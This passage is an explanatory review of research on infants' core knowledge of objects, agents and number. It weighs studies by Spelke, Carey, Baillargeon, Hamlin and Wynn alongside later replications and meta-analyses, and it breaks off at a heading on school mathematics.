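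The infants had noticed the difference between the toys, since they grew bored when shown a duck repeatedly but not when a duck and a ball alternated. Ten-month-olds did no better with familiar objects such as a bottle and a book, even after looking at them for as long as they liked. Among 12-month-olds, 12 of 16 preferred two toys before the events and only four did afterwards, so by that age they expected two. Xu and Carey had predicted that the younger infants would succeed, so their own expectations are less likely to have shaped the results. Van de Walle and colleagues found the same change at 12 months when infants searched for the toys by hand.

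Xu and Carey concluded that infants have a general concept of an object before they have concepts such as *duck* or *ball* that let them judge when one thing cannot be another. They also noticed that infants gain these more specific concepts as they begin to understand nouns. Parents reported that 11 of 13 twelve-month-olds understood at least two of four words for the test objects, while more than half of the ten-month-olds understood at most one. These reports are not very reliable. Parents in one experiment said that 59% of ten-month-olds understood "ball", compared with 8% in the next, though infants of that age failed in both experiments.

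Researchers have since disagreed about what the failure means. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, suggested that the test was too hard because infants had to remember what they saw while the screen was in place and compare it with a new scene without a screen. Infants do better when they can judge a single continuous event. For example, Lin et al. (2024) describe an event in which a large ball goes behind a screen and a small ball comes out. If the screen is too narrow to hide both balls, infants notice that something is wrong. Infants therefore seem to keep track of size and use it in some judgments, but at ten months they do not seem to infer from a difference in appearance that there are two objects.

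### About three at a time

Infants also lose track when there are too many objects. In a task that Lisa Feigenson and Susan Carey developed with Marc Hauser, an experimenter put crackers one at a time into two opaque containers and let the infant crawl to one. Infants of 10 to 12 months chose two crackers over one and three over two, but chose at random between eight and four. Spelke points out that the number of hidden objects made the difference. Eight to four is the same ratio as two to one, so a system that compared amounts by their ratio should have handled both choices equally well.

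The limit seems to apply to each hiding place, because an infant choosing between three crackers and two has to remember five in all. Choosing the three does not prove that infants count, since three crackers are also more food than two.

Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor's box-search task avoids the problem of food. An experimenter puts two objects into a box, one after the other, and secretly takes one out. The infant reaches in, finds the remaining object and hands it over. Infants who saw two objects go in then search longer and more persistently than infants who saw only one. This agrees with the looking-time results, and because the task measures searching, the finding does not depend on what a long look means.

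Researchers often describe the system as a small set of mental pointers, each of which follows one object. A pointer need not include a description of its object, which would explain another result that Spelke reports. An experimenter put two Elmo puppets behind a screen, one after the other, then swapped one for an Ernie puppet before removing the screen. Five-month-olds reacted to the number of puppets but not to the change.

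### The physics-engine account

A list of principles says which events are impossible but not how the mind applies it. Ullman and Tenenbaum's comparison with a physics engine, which Spelke summarises, fills this gap. The engine holds a rough model of the scene in which each object has a size, a coarse shape, a mass, a position and a motion. It moves this model forward one step at a time with a simplified version of Newton's mechanics:

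next state = f(current state) + noise

An example shows how running the engine backwards can reveal a hidden property. Suppose that a ball strikes a box and the box slides a long way. The infant cannot tell by sight whether the ball is heavy or light. If the engine produces a slide of that length in six runs out of ten with a heavy ball and in one out of ten with a light one, and the infant had no opinion beforehand, then Bayes' rule gives:

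P(heavy | long slide) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86

The contact principle allows the box to move once the ball touches it, but it would allow a slide of any length from a ball of any weight. The engine also predicts degrees of surprise, because an engine with some noise in it gives every outcome a probability, whereas a list of principles only sorts events into possible and impossible. Infants should therefore look longer at less probable outcomes. They should be a little surprised if a light ball pushes a box too far and very surprised if the ball passes through the box.

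The account has trouble explaining what infants do not expect. Inertia is basic to Newton's mechanics, and most physics engines include gravity, yet young infants seem to expect neither. An infant's engine would have to leave them out or treat them as very uncertain. That is possible, but a theory that can drop any law infants turn out to ignore is hard to refute. A physics engine also has no built-in limit of three objects, so the limit must come from attention or memory. The duck and the ball are another puzzle, because an engine that stores coarse shape has enough information to tell them apart.

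### Learning which features matter

Baillargeon explains the same gaps by learning. In her theory, infants start with the broad principle of persistence, from which the others follow. Objects go on existing as they are, so they cannot vanish, merge, break apart or change size or colour without a cause. Infants do not at first know which features to attend to. They sort events into kinds, such as occlusion (one object passing behind another), containment (one going into another) and collision (one hitting another), and learn the relevant features separately for each kind.

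*Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* (Theuer, Koch and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this theory with two systems. One keeps a file on each object, with features such as its size, shape and colour. The other interprets physical events and uses only the features it needs from the file. At three and a half months, infants take account of an object's height when the object goes behind something but not when it goes into something, even though they can see the height in both cases.

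Infants learn which features matter by explaining outcomes they did not predict. An infant might notice that some toys disappear into a box while others stick out. It finds that height makes the difference, and persistence explains why, since a tall toy cannot shrink. From then on the infant uses height whenever something goes into a container, but it has to learn about height again for other kinds of event.

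The two accounts differ most clearly here. A physics engine simulates both kinds of event from the same three-dimensional sizes, so an infant who uses height in one should use it in the other. The delay fits Baillargeon's theory better. But both theories could be right, the physics engine account about the calculation and Baillargeon's about the input, if infants simulate events using only the features they have learned to include.

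Action measures support part of her account. Lin et al. cite an experiment in which infants looking for a tall object reached for a tall cover rather than a short one. They also note that infants who know a feature matters for a kind of event may still not use it to work out how many objects are there. For example, 12-month-olds fail to use a difference in size to tell that there are two objects.

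### Sand and water

Infants' concept of an object appears to exclude things that do not hold together, as the principle of cohesion predicts. Huntley-Fenner and Carey replaced toys with piles of sand in a task that tests whether infants keep track of one thing and then another behind a screen, and infants showed no consistent response to the number of piles. Huntley-Fenner et al. (2002) treat this as a difference between objects and "stuff". Infants had similar trouble with piles of small blocks, except where they could see them as separate things.

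Susan Hespos and Lance Rips argue that infants also have expectations about substances. Hespos et al. (2012) review evidence that five-month-olds tell liquids from solids by how they behave. Infants used to a liquid in a glass look longer when a solid that looks the same tumbles out in one piece, and infants used to the solid look longer at the liquid.

This evidence is compatible with Spelke's view that infants learn about substances and have no core system for them, because five-month-olds drink and have baths every day and could have learned about liquids that way. The sand results are also inconclusive, because infants who lose count of piles might have a separate system for substances or none.

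## What do infants expect of agents?

The contact principle applies to inanimate objects, but people and animals start and stop by themselves, so core knowledge theorists propose a separate system for representing agents. Some rules for objects also apply to agents, which cannot pass through walls either. Infants expect agents to move themselves and to take efficient routes to their goals. According to Spelke, they also expect agents to change objects by touching them and to act on what they can perceive. Older infants infer that an agent values a goal more if it worked harder to reach it.

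Sensitivity to self-caused motion appears first. Within days of birth, babies prefer to look at simple shapes that start moving on their own or change speed, according to the review *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023). This preference doesn't show that newborns think the shapes have goals. The evidence that infants attribute goals comes from older babies.

### Goals and detours

In 1998 Amanda Woodward tested whether infants see a reach as aimed at an object or only as a movement. Infants watched a person reach for one of two toys until their looking declined. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In one test event, the arm moved to the same place and grasped the other toy. In the other, it took a new path to grasp the original toy. Infants who had stored the movement should find the new path more novel, and infants who had stored the goal should find the new toy more novel.

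Infants of six and nine months looked longer when the person grasped the new toy, and five-month-olds showed the same pattern more weakly. Infants who saw a rod touch the toy, or a mechanical device grasp it, did not show this pattern. So the hand did more than draw attention to one of the toys.

It is less clear whether infants tie a goal to the person who has it. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, describe a version with 13-month-olds in which a different actor appeared in the test. The infants looked equally long at both events, as if they did not expect the two actors to share a goal. In another study, however, 10-month-olds who had seen one adult choose a toy looked longer when a second adult chose a different one. They did so only if the first adult seemed to have had a choice, and not when she could see that just one toy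 was left.

György Gergely and colleagues (1995) tested whether infants expect agents to act efficiently. Twelve-month-olds watched an animated small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once their looking had declined, the experimenters removed the barrier, and the small circle either made the same jump or went straight to the large circle. Infants looked longer at the jump, which was familiar but no longer had a purpose. A control group that had first seen the same jumps with the barrier out of the way showed no such preference. This answers the persistent objection to the rotating-screen experiment, because infants who merely liked a familiar or larger movement would have looked longer at the jump in both groups.

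Infants might still have expected only that agents move in straight lines. Liu (2021) summarises experiments that she and Spelke ran with six-month-olds to test for a more general expectation that agents use no more effort than they need. In these experiments, the agent had to jump over a new obstacle, so even the most efficient route was curved. Infants looked longer when the agent jumped higher than it needed to, even if it had wasted effort before, so they were not simply expecting it to repeat its past behaviour.

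Three-month-olds are a harder case because they cannot yet reach for things themselves. Liu proposes that they are unsure whether a reach makes anything happen. In a 2013 study, Amy Skerry, Carey and Spelke gave infants of this age mittens that stuck to toys, which let them pick the toys up. The infants expected other people to reach efficiently only after this experience.

Liu, Neon Brooks and Spelke (2019) then obtained the effect without training. Three-month-olds watched a person reach over a barrier to an object, which lit up when the person touched it. With the barrier gone, they looked longer at the same roundabout reach than at a direct one. Other infants saw the same videos, edited so that the object lit up without contact, and did not look longer at either reach. The arm moved identically in both versions, so a preference for curved reaches cannot explain the difference. Infants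 of this age seem to expect an action to be efficient only once they have reason to think it has an effect.

All of these experiments measure a reaction to an event that has already happened. Young children seem much worse at prediction. In the eye-tracking study *Adults, but not preschoolers or toddlers integrate situational constraints* (2021), an agent repeatedly took one of two paths to its goal, and then that path became blocked. Adults looked ahead to the open path, but two-year-olds and five-year-olds looked to the blocked one. As with the falling object and the shelf, noticing a wrong outcome seems easier than predicting the right one.

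### What an agent will pay for a goal

If agents avoid needless effort, the effort that they do make says something about what they want. This is the idea behind Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. The model treats an agent as weighing what a goal is worth against what it takes to get there:

utility = reward − cost

In this model, an agent acts if the utility of acting is above zero, and given a choice it takes the option with the higher utility. An observer can see the action and the obstacle but not the reward, so the observer has to infer the reward from them.

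MIT News describes what the infants saw. A cartoon agent shaped like a ball jumped over a low wall to reach one character but refused to jump a medium wall for it. The agent then jumped the medium wall for a second character and refused a high one. Each jump sets a lower limit on the reward and each refusal sets an upper limit:

cost of low wall < reward of first character < cost of medium wall

cost of medium wall < reward of second character < cost of high wall

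The second character must therefore be worth more to the agent than the first. In the test, the walls were gone and both characters were equally easy to reach. Subtracting the same effort from both rewards leaves the second character with the higher utility, so the agent should go there. Infants looked longer when the agent went to the first.

The refusals provide much of the evidence about which reward is larger. Suppose that jumping the walls takes 2, 5 and 8 units of effort, and that before watching, the observer considers any reward from 0 to 10 equally likely. From the jumps alone, the observer can infer only that the first reward is between 2 and 10 and the second between 5 and 10, so the chance that the second is larger is about 69%. Taking the refusals into account raises it to 100%.

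Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with gaps of different widths and ramps of different steepness, and infants responded in the same way. A high wall, a wide gap and a steep ramp look different, so infants probably compared something more abstract, such as force or effort. The agent also reached both characters equally often, so infants could not have relied on frequency.

This does not show that infants subtract effort from reward. Both goals took equal effort to reach in the test, so a simpler rule, that agents prefer whatever they have worked harder for, makes the same prediction. Distinguishing the two would require a test in which the preferred goal also takes more effort to reach, so that the agent's best choice depends on how much more.

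As infants get older, they seem to consider more of an action's drawbacks, including danger. In *Dangerous Ground* (2022), an agent jumped over trenches of different depths. It never fell, and the jumps were identical, so the only difference was how bad a fall would have been. Infants aged 12 to 15 months inferred which goal the agent preferred from how much danger it accepted to reach each one. Ten-month-olds did not even expect the agent to avoid the deeper trench.

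### Why Spelke adds a system for social beings

Spelke describes the agent system as very general and says it contains little knowledge about people in particular. Newborns pay as much attention to a hen's walking motion as to a human's. Older infants expect a reach to be aimed at an object rather than a place. Three-month-olds do not, although they quickly learn what a particular person is after if they get good evidence. This lack of specific knowledge fits Spelke's argument that an ancient system must have very general content.

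Young infants also show little understanding of how people interact. In a study by Jonathan Beier and Spelke, infants saw two people turn to face each other as they talked. Ten-month-olds expected the two to turn the opposite way after swapping places, so that they still faced each other. Younger infants did not, and they were no more surprised when someone responded to a friendly overture by turning away from the speaker than by turning towards them.

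Yet young infants are very sociable. They return a person's gaze, shift their attention when the person's eyes move, and sometimes copy facial gestures, and infant monkeys and apes do these things too. Spelke explains this combination by proposing a separate core system for social beings. She argues that the two systems compete for attention, so a young infant sees any given movement as either an action with a goal or a social gesture, but not both.

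Her best evidence for this is that objects seem to get in the way of social responses. Nine-month-olds smile at someone who imitates their gestures but not at someone who imitates what they do with objects. At 10 months, infants take toys more readily from people whose speech or singing marks them as a familiar kind of social partner, whereas younger infants take them from anyone. A single system for people would not obviously produce this pattern, because the parents whom infants know best handle objects and engage with their infants all day, often at the same time. But a limit on attention might produce it, because an infant who is busy with a toy has less attention left for a face, whether or not there are two systems.

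Other researchers study the content of the social system by showing infants relationships between third parties. Four-month-olds looked longer at a character who had copied another than at one who had responded differently. Ashley Thomas and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a video of their own parent imitating one of two puppets. Later, both puppets moved their mouths while a voice called the baby's name, and the babies tended to look towards the puppet their parent had imitated. They showed no such tendency when the adult in the video was another baby's parent.

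These results are suggestive, but not all of them have held up, and the evidence from newborns is the weakest. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed infants through their first weeks and found no sign of imitation, though Meltzoff and others dispute how they tested for it. Spelke accepts that only mouth movements give reproducible evidence. Thomas and colleagues reported in 2022 that infants of about nine months treat sharing saliva as a sign of closeness. Infants who had seen a puppet share food with one woman and play ball with another looked first to the food-sharer when the puppet cried. The replication *Do infants use cues of saliva-sharing to infer close relationships?* (2025) found that 29 of 50 infants did so, a split that chance would often produce.

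### Helpers and hinderers

Some well-known experiments seem to contradict Spelke's claim that young infants do not understand social actions. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character with large eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character then pushed it up from below, and on other trials another pushed it back down. When an experimenter held out the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants had no preference when the thing on the hill had no eyes and never moved by itself. Hamlin and Wynn later got similar results with puppets. Five-month-olds reached for a puppet that returned a dropped ball over one that took it away, three-month-olds looked more at the puppet that returned the ball, and 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that helped another to open a box.

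To prefer a helper for helping, an infant must represent one agent's goal as being about another's goal. Spelke thinks simpler explanations are possible. She suggests that babies look at and touch things out of curiosity, and that the helper is more interesting because it ends a string of failures and frees the climber to do something new. Damian Scarf and colleagues had raised a more specific objection in 2012. In the original film the climber bounced up and down at the top of the hill, and when they made it bounce after the hinderer's push instead, infants chose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the eyes of the climber in Scarf's version did not point up the hill, so infants could not tell what it wanted. In her later experiments, infants favoured the helper only when the climber gazed at its goal.

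Other laboratories had trouble replicating the basic preference for helpers. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tested two groups of nine-month-olds with the box display, and neither group's choices differed reliably from chance. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used the hill display with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

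The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories that pool their participants. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, reported the results in 2025. They tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months in 37 laboratories and could use data from 567. In the social version, 49.3% chose the helper. In a version with an inanimate object on the hill, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two didn't differ reliably from each other. A sample this large would almost certainly have revealed a preference even half as strong as the one found in 2007.

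This is a problem for Spelke's explanation as well as Hamlin's. If infants reach for the helper because it made something interesting happen, they should still reach for it. There may be no preference to explain, at least in the hill display. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first decade. They cannot say whether the fault lay with the idea, the display or something else, such as the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on the babies, because all 37 laboratories used the same method.

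Hamlin still holds that social evaluation begins early, and *Core morality?* (2023), her reply to Spelke's book, argues that young infants have a robust understanding of social goals. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) points out that the hill display is one of many. In other studies infants preferred characters who comforted, protected or shared fairly, and meta-analyses that include the failed replications still find an overall preference. In Woo, Tsang and Hamlin's own preregistered experiments, which showed the ball display over video calls, 11-month-olds looked more at the consistent helper than at the consistent hinderer.

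The same experiments suggest that any ability infants have to judge character at this age is fragile. When a puppet acted out of character in one of five events, the results were mixed if that event came last, and infants showed no preference if it came first. An infant who was judging character should still show a preference after one lapse. The meta-analytic argument also depends on many small studies, and results with the hill display have made people doubt studies of that kind.

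In terms of utility, helping someone means raising their reward or lowering their cost. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) describes experiments that directly tested whether infants understand helping. Infants saw one character either make things easier for another or make similar movements that were of little or no use, and they did not distinguish the two events. They did work out what the character receiving help was after, so the animations were not too hard to follow. Infants understood the goal but not the helping, which is roughly the limit that Spelke describes.

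The results are different by 15 months. Woo and Spelke (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed toddlers two characters who each opened a box for a protagonist who wanted a particular toy. When the characters had not seen someone switch the boxes' contents, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the toy used to be. Spelke's own explanation in terms of interesting events does not explain this preference, because that character produced the less interesting outcome.

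### False beliefs

Woo and Spelke's interpretation assumes that toddlers track what others wrongly believe, and the evidence for that claim has weakened. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer if a woman searched for a toy where it really was, although someone had moved it without her seeing. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that 25-month-olds look ahead to where a mistaken person will search. They had data from 20 children, according to *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, and many later attempts to reproduce the result have failed. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a ManyBabies project, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested the easier question of whether people look ahead differently depending on whether an agent knows where a target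 is. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. Even where infants do respond as expected, they may not be thinking about beliefs. Burnside and colleagues found that 16-month-olds expected a newcomer who had not seen the toy being hidden to search as if she shared the first woman's belief. The claim remains unproven for infants, but the case for a core agent system does not depend on it.

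## What sense of number do infants have?

Unlike objects and agents, number is a property of sets, and a set can contain anything, such as dolls, syllables or jumps. Infants seem to have two sources of information about number. They can keep track of about three individual objects, which does not require a concept of three. They can also estimate how many items a larger set contains, an ability psychologists call the approximate number system.

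### One doll and another

The best-known experiment on infants' sense of number used very small sets. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a Mickey Mouse doll on a stage. A screen rose to hide it, and a hand put a second doll behind the screen. Then the screen dropped to reveal either one doll or two. Other infants started with two dolls and saw the hand take one away. Infants looked longer at one doll after the addition and at two dolls after the subtraction. Both groups saw the same two outcomes, so a preference for more dolls, or for fewer, cannot explain the result. Wynn concluded that humans are "innately endowed with arithmetical abilities".

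However, each wrong answer was also the number of dolls the infant had seen at the start, so infants who preferred a familiar sight would have behaved the same way. Wynn's third experiment avoids this problem because the infants first saw one doll, and the addition ended with either two or three. The 16 infants looked for an average of 11.9 seconds at three dolls and 10.0 seconds at two, but infants who preferred seeing more dolls would also have looked longer at three. Neither preference alone explains all three experiments, although the two together could.

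Several teams tested the familiarity explanation by letting infants see the objects for longer before the test. *Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) describes four such studies. Infants still looked longer at the wrong answer in two of them, but familiarity changed what some infants did in the other two. In one of these, *Perception Precedes Computation* (Moore and Cocas, 2006), boys and girls behaved differently, and the boys looked less at the number they had already seen at length. Familiarity therefore has some influence but does not account for the whole pattern.

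Even if infants expect two dolls, they may not be adding numbers. Uller, Carey and colleagues (1999), in *What Representations Might Underlie Infant Numerical Knowledge*, compared two explanations. Infants might have a mental symbol for each number and combine the symbols, or they might open a mental "object file" for each doll and compare the files with what they see on the stage. If infants combined symbols, the timing of the screen should not matter. Yet eight-month-olds succeeded when they saw the first object on the stage before the screen went up, and failed when the experimenters put both objects behind a screen that was already there. The second version is harder for an infant building a model of the scene, because the infant never saw the first object in position. By ten months, infants succeeded in that version as well.

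Two dolls also have twice the visible surface of one, so infants in Wynn's tasks may have responded to area rather than number. Feigenson, Carey and Spelke (2002) separated the two in similar tasks. According to Science News' *Numbers in Mind*, infants took little interest in one large toy that had the same total area as two small ones, even though the number was wrong. This is a problem for Wynn's idea that infants do arithmetic. Object files could explain it more easily, since a file could record an object's size.

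Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019), a critique by a website that checks psychological findings, points out that Wynn's first two experiments only just reached statistical significance, with p-values of .046 and .047 against the usual cut-off of .05. The second came from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given about .09. One result this close to the cut-off would be unremarkable, but two in a row are a reason to look for replications.

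Christodoulou and colleagues combined data from 550 infants, in 26 groups from 12 studies. In 22 of the groups, infants looked longer at the wrong answer, and the average difference was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). The published effect may be too large, because researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments than failures. Five tests for this bias gave different results. By one estimate, it would take 336 unpublished groups with no effect to make the overall result non-significant. Another test estimated that five groups were missing and reduced the effect to 0.24. The largest correction reduced it to about zero, though critics of that method think it penalises small studies too heavily.

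The effect was also clear in puppet shows (0.39) but not in computer displays (0.22, which could be chance), although the difference between these two figures was not significant. The person moving the dolls on a puppet stage knows which outcome is wrong and could unintentionally influence the infant. The effect is probably real but smaller than Wynn's study suggested, and object tracking explains it at least as well as arithmetic does.

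### Estimating larger sets

To rule out object tracking, researchers need sets that are too big to track. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, showed 16 infants a series of pictures of black dots. The size and position of the dots changed from picture to picture, but half of the infants always saw eight dots and the other half always saw 16. Once the infants' looking time had fallen by half, all of them saw new pictures of eight and 16 dots in turn. Twelve of the 16 infants looked longer at the new number, for an average of 6.2 seconds against 4.7 for the familiar one. Another 16 infants, tested the same way with eight and 12 dots, looked about equally at both.

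Later experiments gave the same pattern with larger sets. Six-month-olds distinguished 16 dots from 32 but not from 24. Lipton and Spelke (2003) found the same limit with sounds, using how long infants kept their heads turned towards the speaker as the measure. Infants of this age distinguished eight sounds from 16 but not from 12. Their success therefore depends on the ratio between the numbers, not the difference. They could tell eight sounds from 16 but not 16 dots from 24, although both pairs differ by eight.

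In the standard model of this ability, the mind represents a number as a noisy estimate. If a set has *n* items, the estimate varies around *n* with a standard deviation of *w* × *n*, so the noise grows in proportion to the set. The value *w* measures imprecision, and a smaller *w* means sharper estimates. When someone compares two sets, the noise in both estimates combines, and the discriminability of the two numbers is:

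d = |n₁ − n₂| / (w × √(n₁² + n₂²))

For 8 and 16 dots, the difference is 8 and the square root is √320, or about 17.9, so *d* is 0.45/*w*. For 16 and 32 dots, the difference and the square root both double, so *d* stays the same. Sets of 4 and 12 also differ by 8, but the square root is only √160, or about 12.6, so *d* rises to 0.63/*w*. The table adds 8 against 12 and gives values for *w* = 0.5. Its last column gives the chance that someone comparing the two estimates would pick the larger set.

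| Sets | Ratio | d | d if w = 0.5 | Chance of picking the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 12 | 1.5 | 0.28/w | 0.55 | 71% |
| 8 and 16 | 2 | 0.45/w | 0.89 | 81% |
| 16 and 32 | 2 | 0.45/w | 0.89 | 81% |
| 4 and 12 | 3 | 0.63/w | 1.26 | 90% |

These figures illustrate the model and are not fitted to infant data. The value of 0.5 is arbitrary, and infants in these experiments never had to pick the larger set. The model also predicts that performance declines gradually as the ratio shrinks, whereas an experiment with 16 infants can only show whether the group passed or failed.

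Infants' estimates of number become more precise during the first year, so *w* in the model falls with age. According to Coubart (2014), newborns need a ratio of three to one to tell two numbers apart, six-month-olds two to one, and nine-month-olds three to two.

Infants also seem to add and subtract large sets. In *Large-Number Addition and Subtraction by 9-Month-Old Infants*, McCrink and Wynn (2004) tested sums beyond the tracking limit. In the subtraction test, a screen hid ten objects and five of them moved back into view. Infants looked longer if the screen then rose to show ten objects than if it showed five. The displays controlled for total area and outline length. The evidence is modest, however. The meta-analysis lists two groups of 13 infants from this study. One looked for 10.3 seconds at the wrong answer and 7.4 at the right one, but the other looked for 9.1 and 8.0 seconds,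 a difference that could easily be chance.

### Newborns and syllables

There is evidence that babies have a sense of number at about two days old. In *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009) played syllables to newborns in a Paris maternity hospital. Each baby heard one syllable repeated a fixed number of times, such as four or twelve, then a pause, then another syllable repeated the same number of times. After two minutes, with the sounds still playing, the baby saw four pictures in turn. Two had as many coloured shapes as each sequence had syllables, and two had a different number.

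| Numbers | Babies who looked longer at the matching number |
|---|---|
| 4 and 12 | 15 of 16 |
| 6 and 18 | 15 of 16 |
| 4 and 8 | 11 of 16 |

The first two results are very strong for infant research. The third is weak and reliably different from the other two, as expected if newborns need a ratio of about three to one to tell two numbers apart. The babies matched sounds to pictures, so they cannot have relied on how either one looked or sounded. Izard and colleagues also matched the total length of the sequences, and the size and spacing of the shapes, across the two numbers.

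These controls don't rule out that babies linked faster speech with a fuller picture, which would have led to the same choices without any sense of number. When 12 syllables take as long as four, they come three times as fast, and a picture with more shapes of the same size has more colour in it. The study also excluded 50 babies, mostly because they were fussy or fell asleep, while 48 completed it. Excluding this many is not unusual at this age, but the results describe only the half or so of the babies who were calm enough to test.

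It is odd that newborns match number across sight and sound when older infants do not do so reliably. In early studies, infants of several months looked longer at three objects when they heard three drumbeats, but later studies found no preference or the opposite one. Izard and colleagues suggest that older infants pay more attention to the particular sights and sounds, which hides the number they have in common. That could be right, but they proposed it to explain conflicting results, and it needs to be tested separately.

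### Number or amount?

The main objection to this research is that number rarely varies alone. If 16 dots are the same size as eight dots, they also cover twice the area and have twice the total perimeter. Keeping the total area constant requires making the 16 dots smaller. If both sets fill the same space, the 16 dots are more crowded. An infant could respond to any of these differences instead of number.

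Xu and Spelke controlled different properties at different stages of the experiment. In the first stage, the pictures of eight dots and of 16 dots filled the same space and contained about the same total amount of black, so they differed in dot size and crowding. In the test, dot size and crowding were the same for both numbers, so the pictures differed in total black and overall width. Infants who remembered the crowding would have found both test pictures equally new, because the new level was midway between the two old ones. Infants who remembered the total black would have reacted in the same way whichever number they had seen first. So neither crowding nor total black could produce a preference for the new number both in infants who first saw eight dots and in those who first saw 16.

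They also intended to match total outline, but the dot sizes they report do not support this. A dot's outline is π times its diameter, so eight dots with an average diameter of 1.83 centimetres have a total outline of about 46 centimetres, and 16 dots averaging 1.30 centimetres have about 65. In the test, the totals were about 38 centimetres for eight dots and 75 for 16. The picture with the new number therefore also had the less familiar outline, and an infant who noticed only outlines would have looked longer at it. This means the experiment cannot show whether infants responded to number or outline. Coubart reports that six-month-olds still distinguish sets with a ratio of two to one when researchers also control for total outline, so the conclusion does not depend on this study alone.

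Spelke reported in 2000 that six-month-olds failed to tell one dot from two, or two from three, with the controls that Xu and Spelke had used for larger sets. Infants that age had told eight from 16, which have the same ratio as one and two. Spelke proposes that infants treat a few dots as individuals and attend to properties of each one, such as its size, but attend to many dots as a set because they cannot follow each one. She gives two further reasons to think infants use separate systems for small and large sets. First, they can handle only about three items in a small set, while their ability to compare large sets depends on the ratio between them. Second, they can track a few objects that go out of sight one at a time, but not many, which is why they chose at random between eight hidden crackers and four.

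This division works less well for events. Wynn found that six-month-olds distinguish two jumps of a puppet from three, although a jump is not an object. In *Crossing the Boundary* (2025), ten-month-olds distinguished sequences of two syllables from those of three and of four, with no sign of the break between small and large sets that researchers find with visible objects. Either the tracking system follows sounds as well as objects, or the boundary between the two systems falls at a different number for sounds.

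Other researchers doubt that either number or area is the right answer. Cantrell, Boyer and colleagues (2015) tested a third idea, the signal clarity hypothesis, which holds that infants learn whatever stays regular across the pictures and that the experimenter's controls make some regularities clearer than others. An infant might notice number in one experiment and miss it in another, depending on how much everything else varied. The study tested nine-month-olds on two objects versus four and three versus four, and the hypothesis predicted when they succeeded. If it is right, infants may fail under strict controls even though they have a sense of number, and may succeed in one experiment even though number is not what they usually notice.

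The quality of the published evidence is also a concern. Smyth and Ansari (2020), in *Do infants have a sense of numerosity*, analysed the published p-values with a p-curve. If an effect is real, significant p-values should cluster well below .05, but if researchers have published only lucky results, they should not. The infant results showed this clustering for small sets, large sets, and studies that matched sights with sounds. But the results were less robust for large sets, which provide the best evidence for an approximate number system, and the studies were too small. Smyth and Ansari call for bigger replications.

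In her 2024 summary of *What Babies Know*, Spelke used "approximate number system" as another name for the core number system. She later called this misleading in her reply to commentators, because no one knows whether the imprecision is in the core system itself, in the perceptual systems that supply it, or in the systems for memory, action and thought that use its output. The model's *w* measures the combined noise of every stage from perception to response.

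In *False Approximations of the Approximate Number System*, people saw identical displays in two tasks. They needed a ratio of about 1.33 to detect a change, which is roughly the task infants are given, but a ratio of 1.08 was enough when they judged between two sets, the usual test for older children and adults. Some of the improvement researchers see between infancy and adulthood may therefore come from the change of task.

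### From estimates to whole numbers

Neither system can represent exactly seven. Object tracking is exact but stops at about three, and it represents "an object and another object" without any symbol for the pair. The approximate number system has no upper limit but cannot separate neighbouring numbers. In the model, d is 0.45/w for one and two but only 0.08/w for eight and nine, so each added item makes less difference, whereas whole numbers are evenly spaced. Spelke adds that the two systems compete for an infant's attention, so infants can represent either the individuals or the set, but not both at once. To understand "three shoes", a child has to think of both three separate shoes and one group of three.

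Children can recite the number words well before they understand them. In 1990 Wynn asked children aged two to four to give her a certain number of toy fish from a pile. The youngest gave one fish when she asked for one, and grabbed a handful when she asked for any other number. The handful was never just one fish, so they knew that the other words meant more than one. About nine months later, children also understood "two", and about three months after that, "three". Some time later, they seemed to work out how counting works, and they used it to give any number they could count to.

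Spelke proposed in 2000 that children combine the two systems with the help of number words. At first, children take "one" to mean much the same as "a", and connect it to tracking a single object. They take every other number word to mean "some", and connect it to the estimate of a set. To learn "two", they must put these together and think of a set made up of an object and another object. Once they have done the same for "three", they can notice that going from "two" to "three" adds one object. They then generalise that each word in the counting list stands for one more than the word before. Carey's account has the same final step, but she holds that children first learn the small number words through object tracking alone, and connect the words to approximate estimates only later.

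Either way, the final step goes beyond the evidence. The meanings of the first three words fit "each word adds one", but they also fit a list in which larger words mean only "a lot", as they did for the child a few months earlier. Something must lead children to favour the first rule, and neither object tracking nor estimation does so directly. The fixed order of the counting list probably helps, and the grammar that groups number words together might too.

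If counting words are important, people without them should have difficulty with exact numbers. Spelke cites studies of deaf adults who grew up without a conventional sign language and communicated with their hearing families through their own gestures. Some of these studies found that the adults had only a limited grasp of exact number. This supports the idea that language matters, but these adults also missed most of the schooling and everyday practice with numbers that a shared language makes possible.

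### Does a better number sense improve school mathematics?

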